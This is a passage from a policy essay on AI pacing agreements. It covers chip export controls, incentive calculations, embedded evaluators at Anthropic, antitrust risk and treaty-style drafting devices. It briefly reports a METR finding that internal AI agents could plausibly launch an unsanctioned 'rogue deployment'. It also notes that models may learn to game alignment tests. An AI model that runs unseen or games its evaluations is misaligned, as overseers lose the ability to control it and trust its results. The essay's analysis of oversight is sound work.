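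Critics say this deal rewarded a weapons programme, since only a country that had one could receive the benefits. North Korea also escalated before the deal, announcing in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and unloading fuel from its reactor in 1994. It then secretly pursued uranium enrichment while still receiving oil. The deal collapsed after the US confronted North Korea over enrichment in October 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and tested a bomb in 2006.

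Defenders reply that the freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. North Korea never completed its two unfinished reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The US side also delivered the promised oil late and never finished the promised light-water reactors. North Korea had started its reactor in 1986, long before it could have expected this reward.

Both accounts can be right, because they concern different decisions. The prospect of a deal makes having a programme to trade more valuable. Once there is a deal, payments that stop if the programme restarts make restarting less attractive. Suppose resuming is worth 3 to a government, staying frozen is worth 1, and the payments are worth 2.5. The net gain from resuming falls from 2 to −0.5 as long as the payments continue. But having a programme also becomes worth 2.5 more to any government that could get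 the same offer by building one.

Chips are a riskier concession than the fuel oil supplied to North Korea, which could not be made into plutonium, because China could use them to train the models that a pacing agreement was meant to delay. Supplying chips would therefore make breaking the agreement more rewarding, which is a strong reason for the US to release them in stages that it can halt.

### Whether China wants the chips

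A promise of American chips is a weak incentive if China plans to do without them. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Chinese authorities don't want American chips in their AI systems because the US could exploit that dependence at any time. He says they would accept weaker chips from Huawei and other local suppliers for a while to avoid depending on the US. In his view, export controls only help the Chinese government's push for self-sufficiency.

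The Chinese government's behaviour partly supports MacCarthy. The Carnegie Endowment reports that it has signalled it will make customers keep using Huawei products, with foreign chips filling the gaps. In May 2026, Trump and Xi met without any notable discussion of chip controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing feeling less urgency about getting relief. But the Carnegie Endowment also notes that China's drive to make its own technology long predates the restrictions on AI chips. If so, lifting the restrictions wouldn't end that drive, and MacCarthy's case that they are counterproductive needs evidence that they have sped it up.

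Chinese companies still want American hardware. They had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, though that figure doesn't show how many were delivered. They also rent and smuggle chips on a large scale. The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, which suggests that China has a use for the chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports analysts' view that tighter controls could partly constrain China's access to advanced computing, while demand for affordable AI services could accelerate the move to domestic chips.

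How soon China could replace American chips is disputed. Huang has described China as "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, a former US official who helped tighten the controls, took the opposite view in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment: Quantifying China's Compute Shortfall*. In a Hudson Institute paper, David Feith likewise calls computing power China's main chokepoint, but warns that the American advantage will last only if US policy preserves it.

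In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projected how many times more computing power the US would have than Chinese companies under two policies. Under the transactional policy, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through US cloud providers. Under the strict policy, the US enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and rolls back the H200 licences.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
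|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These projections allow a test of the self-sufficiency argument. If Chinese production would grow quickly under strict controls but slowly under the transactional policy, the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and in 2027 it is much larger under strict controls. So even if strict controls push China to make its own chips, they don't leave it with more computing power relative to the United States by 2030 than the transactional policy would, unless its production grows faster than in Rhodium Group's optimistic case.

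American bargaining power depends on how much of China's computing the US could take away, not on the size of the American advantage. If total American computing power is the same under both policies, switching from the transactional policy to the strict one would cut China's computing power in 2030 by about 70 percent if its own chip production has grown slowly, and by 40 percent if it has grown quickly. These figures overstate the effect of a sudden cut-off, since the US can't take back chips it has already sold. They suggest that growth in China's own production would weaken American leverage without eliminating it.

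Some proposals try to keep China buying American technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* contrasts a "freeze-in-place" policy, which aims to hold China's technology at its current level, with a "sliding scale", which allows better exports over time in the hope of deepening China's dependence. A proposal in AI Frontiers would peg the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, to keep the American advantage fixed. Each improvement in Chinese chips would then entitle China to better American ones. That would reward the Chinese government for funding its chipmakers, even though the imports would compete with their products.

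### Threatening to throttle

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the US must be prepared to use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. This is a harder line than they took in April 2025, when they urged the two countries to back a joint lab in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025).

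The threat would be to tighten chip export controls if China races to develop AI, and not to tighten them if it proceeds at a measured pace. This has one clear advantage over rewarding restraint, in that China gains nothing by enlarging its programme beforehand.

In the running example, the laggard, here China, values a joint pause at 0.5 and a joint race at 1. Under a matching pledge, its incentive gap (the gain from racing rather than pausing) is therefore +0.5. Suppose throttling would lower China's payoff by 1, and the US would throttle with probability b if China raced and a if China paused. The gap is then 0.5 − (b − a), so the threat of throttling works only if b exceeds a by more than 0.5.

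| Chance of throttling if China races (b) | Chance of throttling if China paces (a) | Incentive gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | −0.2 |
| 60% | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | +0.2 |

Recent American policy resembles the last row more than the first. The November rule tightened controls with no condition that China pace its AI development. MacCarthy lists several bills in Congress that would tighten them further, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Tao reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has promised stricter controls if the US confirms that some of its most advanced chips have reached China. That condition concerns smuggling, so China could meet it without slowing its AI development.

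Some supporters of pacing make this worse by also calling for the strictest possible export controls, as Rhodium Group notes. Such controls may protect the American lead, but they would leave the US with few further restrictions to threaten. Advocates have to choose how far they would loosen the controls in return for a deal.

Whether the US would follow through is also uncertain. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and The Straits Times credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. American officials also disagree with one another. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Trump said that one of his officials wanted to be friendly with China and another wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. China would have trouble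 seeing either a firm threat or a firm assurance in these mixed positions.

A threat can also make a rival hurry to become independent. Suppose that with enough chips of its own China would lose only 0.2 from throttling instead of 1. Take the most favourable row of the table, in which the US throttles 80 percent of the time if China races and 10 percent if it paces. China's payoffs then depend on what its own chips would cost it:

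| China's choice | Own chips cost 0.6 | Own chips cost 0.3 | Own chips already paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, relying on US chips | 0.40 | 0.40 | – |
| Pace, with its own chips | −0.12 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Race, relying on US chips | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| Race, with its own chips | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Incentive gap between the best options | −0.16 | +0.14 | +0.36 |

When chip independence is expensive, China does best by pacing and continuing to buy American chips. Once the cost falls below 0.44, China does better by building its own chips and racing, which is the opposite of what the US wanted from the threat. It also matters here whether the US can assure China that it won't be throttled while it paces. If there is a 50% chance that it will be, independence would save China 0.4 even if it had no intention of racing, so it would be worth buying at a cost of 0.3.

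China already seems to be paying much of that cost. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance while Washington wavers, and the Carnegie Endowment has evidence that this effort began before the chip controls. This weakens the threat but does not make it useless. The threat is strongest now and will weaken further as Chinese production grows, so an American government that wanted to trade it for pacing would have to do so within a few years and specify what China must do to avoid it.

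So far the US has not made that demand. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI with a line for reporting safety incidents, and they kept chip controls out of it. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that some experts fear tighter controls could endanger such talks by antagonising China. Keeping the subjects apart gives the incident line some protection, since neither government can easily withhold a warning about a dangerous AI system to get a better deal on chips. It also means China can't currently get more chips or avoid restrictions by slowing down.

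## Checking, enforcing and lawfully agreeing a joint commitment

If the United States offered China chips in return for slowing down, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as slowing down and who would check. Companies that promise to match each other's restraint have the same problem, and US law may also forbid competitors to agree to hold back their products.

### What a rival has to be able to see

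A released model is the easiest thing to check, because anyone with an account can test it, including competitors. But a company can keep a promise not to release new models while racing to develop them in private, and the longer its rivals take to notice, the more it gains. Models can also do harm before they are released. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

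| What the pledger needs to know | Who can check now | How a violator could hide a breach |
|---|---|---|
| What released models can do | Anyone with access | Keep a stronger version in house |
| What internal models can do | Evaluators the company admits | Show them an older or weaker model |
| Whether a large training run is under way | Staff, and evaluators who can see computing records | Split the run up, call it something else or use another company's chips |
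| Whether safeguards work | Testers, for filters on released models; evaluators with inside access, for security | Strengthen safeguards for the test and relax them later |
| Where chips are | Export officials, from sales records; satellite analysts, for large data centres | Smuggle chips or rent them through an intermediary |
| What chips are doing | The data centre's operator, and anyone it admits | Describe training as work for customers |

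Checking that a large data centre exists is easier than checking what its chips are doing. Satellites can photograph its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but the photographs don't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model. The AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause depends on telling those two uses apart, so it puts auditors inside each company.

Government testers already have some access to AI models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports agreements that let the US government test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) describes a later scheme under which companies can submit models up to 30 days before public release. Testing at that stage may catch a dangerous product, but the company has already finished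 the model, so it is too late to enforce a pause in training.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that there is much to verify yet. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may just have learned to game them.

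Her objection is much stronger against some conditions than others. An evaluator with access to computing records can establish whether a company has started pretraining. But Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence that each of them can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a competitor meets that standard, even if they had seen every document.

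### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, who work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Their job is to check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He called this arrangement the key step for verifying any pacing commitment and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

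Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out.

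METR had less freedom under the older terms that governed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have blocked the whole review, though it removed nothing.

METR published its first high-access assessment on November 5. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

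The assessment exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference is small, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is also 2, so a competitor relying on the public report would have thought the company more clearly below the threshold than its own staff did.

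METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's reasoning more directly in May, finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks accountants' conflict-of-interest rules would force METR to withdraw.

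The staffing problem looks fixable, since two and a half people at each of five companies would make about a dozen. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank supervisor has legal powers and METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's criticisms are some evidence that it would not protect its host. But they concern the quality of arguments that Anthropic chose to show it, so they are weaker evidence that METR would catch a company deliberately hiding a training run.

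The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, extends outside checks to other companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including any attempt to hack other systems
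- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is also of limited use for a matching pledge because its audits cover whether a company's controls work, not how fast the company is advancing, so a developer could pass every audit while racing.

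### Reporting on one company to another

A competitor clause requires evidence about another company. Embedded evaluators are the obvious people to supply it, but their current terms make that harder. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's assessment to keep the evidence from competitors.

Anthropic has refused other readers too. On November 27 the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that it could not provide the missing material even to the committee, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic has a reasonable excuse, because details that prove how fast it is moving could also help competitors move faster, and releasing them could then speed up the race that the evaluators are supposed to help slow.

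A competitor may not need the details, though. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. An evaluator with staff in two companies could tell each company whether the other had kept to the agreed terms, without revealing anything else. METR has already examined internal models at four companies, so such an arrangement could build on that work.

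The deterrent effect of such a verdict depends on every step between a breach and the rival hearing of it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the evaluator has access to the evidence of a breach, an 80 percent chance that it then recognises the breach, and a 50 percent chance that the company lets it tell the rival. The rival then hears of only 32 percent of breaches, just below the one-third that the running example requires even when there are no false alarms. If the company could not block the verdict, the rival would hear of 64 percent, which is more than enough.

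A common evaluator would also be a target because it would hold several companies' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Someone who stole a common evaluator's secrets could learn how several leading developers train their models, which would help a lagging developer most.

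### What a breach would cost

Detection deters racing only if it leads to a penalty. In the running example, a company gains 1 by racing while its rival pauses. If the company has a 40 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 2.5 for the expected loss to outweigh that gain.

Damage to reputation is the only penalty that needs no prior arrangement. But the damage is hard to predict, and a company can reduce it by calling the breach a revision of its policy. Anthropic's critics were angry when it dropped its promise to pause, but none of them could fine it. Damage to reputation is also a weak penalty for a company that nobody expected to behave well.

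Competitors can penalise a breach by withdrawing their own cooperation. If they resume racing, the cheat's payoff falls from 3 under the joint pause to 1 for as long as the race lasts. The honest companies lose just as much, and the public faces more danger. Competitors could instead withhold something smaller, such as warnings about attacks or the results of safety research, but a reckless company is more dangerous to everyone without that information.

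A contract can fix the penalty in advance. Each company could sign separately with a common auditor and leave a deposit that it forfeits if the auditor finds a breach. Having the auditor decide whether a breach occurred removes some of the temptation to falsely accuse a rival. However, US courts generally won't enforce a sum set as a punishment rather than as a reasonable estimate of the loss, and an auditor loses little when its client trains a model. The strongest sanction in such a contract may be the auditor's right to announce the breach, which again relies on reputation, and a company can also decline to renew the contract.

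A legislature can set whatever penalty it chooses for breaking a statute, up to the loss of the right to train large models. A statute also binds companies that would never have signed a pledge, and it can give inspectors access that the company cannot withdraw. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The accord's signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. But statutes are slow to pass and amend, and a statute of this kind would have to describe a technology that has already made several companies' own definitions outdated.

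### A joint pause as an output restriction

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning without hearing any justification. One is an output restriction, in which competitors agree to limit what they make or sell. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a coordinated pause has this form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

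The suspicion has some basis. A pause would save each developer the cost of its next training run, and customers who wanted a better model couldn't get one from a competitor. Companies with no interest in safety might want a pause for those reasons.

Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about televised college football, that courts ordinarily treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case because college sport can't exist without some agreement between the teams, but it still ruled against the restriction. AI developers would struggle to argue for the same treatment, since each can sell a model without its competitors' help.

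The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model's failure on a test for dangerous capabilities leads its developer, and then others with similar models, to pause:

| Version | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | There is no agreement |
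| Each company contracts separately with a common auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate | The companies sign nothing with one another, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High | Competitors have promised each other to cut supply, which courts may condemn per se |

Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic policy, which rests on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the transaction. But a company could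 face years of litigation before learning whether a judge agrees. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

This liability affects the incentive gap in the same way as a fine for keeping the promise. In the running example, a matching pledge has a gap of −2 under perfect monitoring. If a joint pause exposes each company to an expected legal loss of 1, and racing does not, the gap goes from −2 to −1. At an expected loss of 2, the gap is zero and the pledge no longer gives either company a reason to pause.

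### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the leaders of the other three companies publicly accepted Amodei's proposal the day he made it. The plaintiffs claim that the companies thereby agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription.

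A public offer to slow down is not an agreement until somebody accepts it, so the case depends partly on whether the replies counted as acceptance. The replies set no date, no limit on training and no means of checking compliance. This vagueness should help the companies in court, because it is hard to identify what they agreed to do, but it also made the replies of little use to competitors.

According to Felstead, commitment, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection might make a pause effective, but they also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A start date in the pledge would let rivals know when to stop, but it would also help a plaintiff show when supply fell. Audit reports that reassure each company that the others have stopped would also be good evidence in court that they stopped together. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators carries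 little of this risk because the company made it alone. The risk rises once an evaluator's finding about one company determines what another has to do.

Amodei had foreseen this problem, writing in his essay that the government need not take part in talks between companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. Both can be right, since OpenAI can admit auditors on its own, while an agreement between companies to limit training may need an exemption. A waiver that only committed federal agencies not to sue would still leave the companies open to suits by states and by private plaintiffs such as these subscribers.

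The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between profit-making companies. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption. Felstead wants a lawful route to a pause but opposes a general exemption, preferring a narrow mechanism with conditions. The AI industry is concentrated enough to deserve close attention from antitrust enforcers, and companies could use a broad exemption as cover for ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and new guidance could specify when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of being automatically condemned.

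If Congress passed a statute requiring developers to stop when a model crossed a stated threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its competitors. The commitment could then have a start date, audits and penalties without these becoming evidence against the company. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term, and Trump has since rejected calls for regulation. A US statute also wouldn't bind developers in China. To bind developers in both countries, the two governments would have to reach an agreement and each write it into its own law.

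## Drafting devices that remove the perverse reward

What a rival can gain from a commitment depends on its terms, whether it rests on a statute, a contract or reputation. Drafters can shrink the reward for the wrong conduct with several devices. Economists have tested some of these devices in laboratories, and the carbon market is an example of what can happen without them.

### Fixed past baselines

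Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a scheme called Joint Implementation let projects in one industrialised country earn credits for cutting emissions and sell those credits to another. Four Russian plants earned credits by destroying two waste gases, HFC-23 and SF6. Both gases trap a great deal of heat, so destroying them earned many credits, with one tonne of SF6 earning 23,900. In mid-2011 a credit sold for more than €10, so each tonne of SF6 brought in over €239,000, far more than it cost to destroy.

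Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied the plants' records, and *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015) summarises their findings. Two of the projects began with rules designed to prevent payment for inflated waste. In June 2011 they dropped those rules, backdating the change to January 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, the plants produced more waste gas than ever before, mostly by making more waste per tonne of product rather than more product. At one plant, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, waste SF6 rose from 2 percent of useful output before crediting began to 16.9 percent afterwards. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the four plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 percent of those issued for periods without safeguards.

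The timing is hard to explain innocently, and plants in a parallel scheme for developing countries behaved similarly. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that these plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it. One plant stopped production when its credits ran out and restarted when it became eligible again, according to EIA, an environmental campaign group.

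A fixed past baseline rewards only reductions below what a rival was doing before it could have expected a reward. A rival that builds up now can't raise that baseline, but it may be able to rewrite the record. The original documents for two of the Russian projects said the plants were already destroying some of their HFC-23, but revised documents in 2011 said the plants had destroyed none. A different auditor confirmed each version.

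The baseline period also has to end before anyone expects a deal. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* describes plants that raised production from 2001 to 2004, when the developing-country scheme was setting its baselines, and later received too many credits. Other plants received too few, so the errors may have cancelled out, but a drafter dealing with only one or two rivals can't count on that happening.

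Limits on computing power can reward a build-up in the same way. Suppose two governments plan to limit each side to 80 percent of the AI chips it holds on the day they sign. One has 100,000 chips when talks begin and would normally have 200,000 at signing six months later, so its limit would be 160,000. If it buys another 50,000 before signing, its limit rises to 200,000. The governments could instead set the limit at 160 percent of what each side held when talks began. This government's limit would still be 160,000, but buying more chips would no longer raise it.

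The governments would still argue about the baseline date. If chip stocks double every six months, as Gan assumes, setting the date six months earlier halves the limit. A side with smuggled chips would also have to admit to them or accept a lower limit.

An absolute limit avoids the argument about past holdings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed AI agreements, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations. One sets the limit at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousandfold range. An absolute limit also allows a laggard training runs as large as the leader's, which makes the deal more attractive to a rival that resents being second.

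Both kinds of limit have a weakness, which is that they measure computing power rather than what a model can do. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued improvements in training methods and examined how many of them researchers could have developed under various compute caps. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. The same number of operations will therefore produce stronger models over time, and a limit that is never lowered will gradually stop constraining capabilities.

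### Quorums

A *quorum* lets a pause go ahead once enough rivals have joined, even if some have not. If each of five rivals complies independently with probability 0.9, all five comply with probability 0.59 and at least four with probability 0.92. But with a quorum of four, about a third of the time the pause will go ahead while one rival keeps racing.

Whether that is worth accepting depends on how much harm one company can do. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on the most capable developer. If that developer refuses, the other four reduce the danger very little by stopping. A refuser that is well behind does less harm at first, but its lag is a poor predictor of how long it will take to catch up. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind a paused leader takes 12 months to catch up if most of its progress has come from the leader's ideas, but 4.4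 months if it has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't need to borrow ideas.

A quorum also changes the incentive to comply. Suppose a company's payoff is 3 if all five companies pause, 4 if it alone races, 2 if it pauses while one other company races, and 1 if the pause collapses. Suppose also that each of the other four complies with probability 0.9.

| Rule | Company's payoff if it races | Company's payoff if it pauses | Incentive gap |
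|---|---|---|---|
| All five must pause | 1.00 | 2.31 | −1.31 |
| At least four must pause | 2.97 | 2.60 | +0.36 |

If all five companies are needed, any company that races ends the pause, but if four are enough, each would like to be the exception. If they all reason this way, the 0.9 in the calculation is too optimistic. A quorum therefore needs a penalty for staying out, which here must exceed 0.36 for the company that races. Without a penalty, the quorum protects the pause against accidental or isolated refusals but encourages deliberate ones.

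Almost all international environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015) had players vote on the minimum and then decide whether to join. The rule worked very well when the best outcome required everyone to join. When it required only some of them, players often deliberately blocked profitable agreements, perhaps because they thought it unfair to let others free ride.

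Rivals also disagree about how high a quorum should be. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (Kesternich, 2016) reports a survey of climate negotiators. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power tended to want large minimum memberships, while those from industrialised countries favoured a small group of the biggest emitters. Delegates from countries in economic transition preferred thresholds low enough for an agreement to start without them. An AI company that argues for a low quorum may likewise be hoping to stay out of the agreement.

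Which companies have joined is a better test than how many. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts with the United States and China, on the argument that together they could attract nearly all other states. Similarly, a pause among companies would start once every developer near the frontier had joined, without waiting for those far behind.

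### Graded matching

A matching pledge can scale with the rival's restraint. If the payoffs in the running example change in proportion to restraint, a rival gets 1 + 3y − x, where x is its own restraint, y is the pledger's, and both run from 0 for racing to 1 for a full pause. If the pledger matches restraint exactly, the rival gets 1 + 2x, so each extra tenth of restraint raises its payoff by 0.2. Partial matching also rewards restraint, as long as the pledger matches more than a third of it. Two companies that don't trust each other could therefore start with small cuts, and a false alarm about a small breach would reduce the rival's payoff only slightly.

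The weakness is the assumption that danger falls in proportion to the cut. If the danger starts at a particular level of capability that both companies will pass anyway, a 10 percent cut may do little more than delay them slightly.

With more than two developers, each needs to know how many others will join. A *conditional contribution mechanism* collects everyone's conditions and finds the largest group whose members' conditions are all met. Suppose five developers send their terms to an auditor. Three will pause if at least two others do, one will pause only if all four others do, and one refuses to pause. The auditor announces that the first three will pause, since that meets the terms of all five.

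*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested this with 195 participants, mostly students, in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, participants could keep 10 points or put them into a common project, where each 10-point contribution paid 6 points to every member of the group. Each participant ended the round with 30 points if everyone gave and 10 if nobody did. But a participant who simply chose whether to give was 4 points better off keeping the points, whatever the others did.

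Some groups chose directly whether to give. In the others, participants stated how many fellow members had to give before they would, and a computer carried out the largest set of contributions that met everyone's terms. Over the last ten rounds, the results were:

| | Conditional pledges | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits from the project, and all know it | 93% gave | 60% gave |
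| Some may not benefit, and only they know it | 81% of those who benefited gave | 53% of those who benefited gave |

Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.008), although the top row is based on only 15 groups. Giving declined over time under direct choice, as it usually does in such experiments, but not under conditional pledges.

The advantage comes from being able to offer more without risking a loss. If three members are giving, they get 18 points each and the other two get 28. Each of those two can safely offer to give if all four others do, because the offer takes effect only when everyone gives and receives 30. Once both have made this offer, everyone gives. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) call such offers "unexploitable" in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*. They prove that if people keep choosing unexploitable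 offers that leave them no worse off, a group can settle only on an outcome where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Only about half of the participants' messages in the 2015 experiment met this standard, but the groups that settled still reached efficient outcomes.

The incentive to drop out depends on how many others each participant requires. If all five participants require the other four to take part, anyone who drops out makes everyone else stop too, and their own payoff falls from 30 points to 10. If they require only three others, one can drop out while the rest continue and get 34 points, which is the same temptation that a quorum creates.

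In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) let people make graded conditional offers, such as 4 units if the group gives 15 in total. When participants knew one another's payoffs, almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient, and people gave significantly more than they did without conditions. When they didn't know the payoffs, giving without conditions worked equally well. Developers know little about how their rivals value a pause, so this result is a reason for caution about expecting conditional offers to work better than unconditional ones.

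In all these experiments, participants could not break a pledge once the computer had accepted it. An auditor, by contrast, can calculate which developers should pause but can't make them do it. In the last rounds of the 2015 experiment, a few participants in the groups with private information also tried to free-ride, and contributions collapsed even more sharply than under direct choice.

### What conditional commitments can achieve in theory

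*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in two-player games with finitely many options, conditional commitments can in principle sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone. For each game, the paper constructs a set of commitments under which all such outcomes are equilibria. In the running example, a company can guarantee itself 1 by racing, so the joint pause, worth 3 to each company, qualifies.

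The proof assumes that both players know the payoffs, that each commitment responds to the other player's full commitment, and that players do what their commitments prescribe. Either player may decline to commit. Kalai and colleagues describe the commitments as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and they leave partly observable and gradual commitments as open questions. Those questions clearly apply to companies with secret models and revisable policies.

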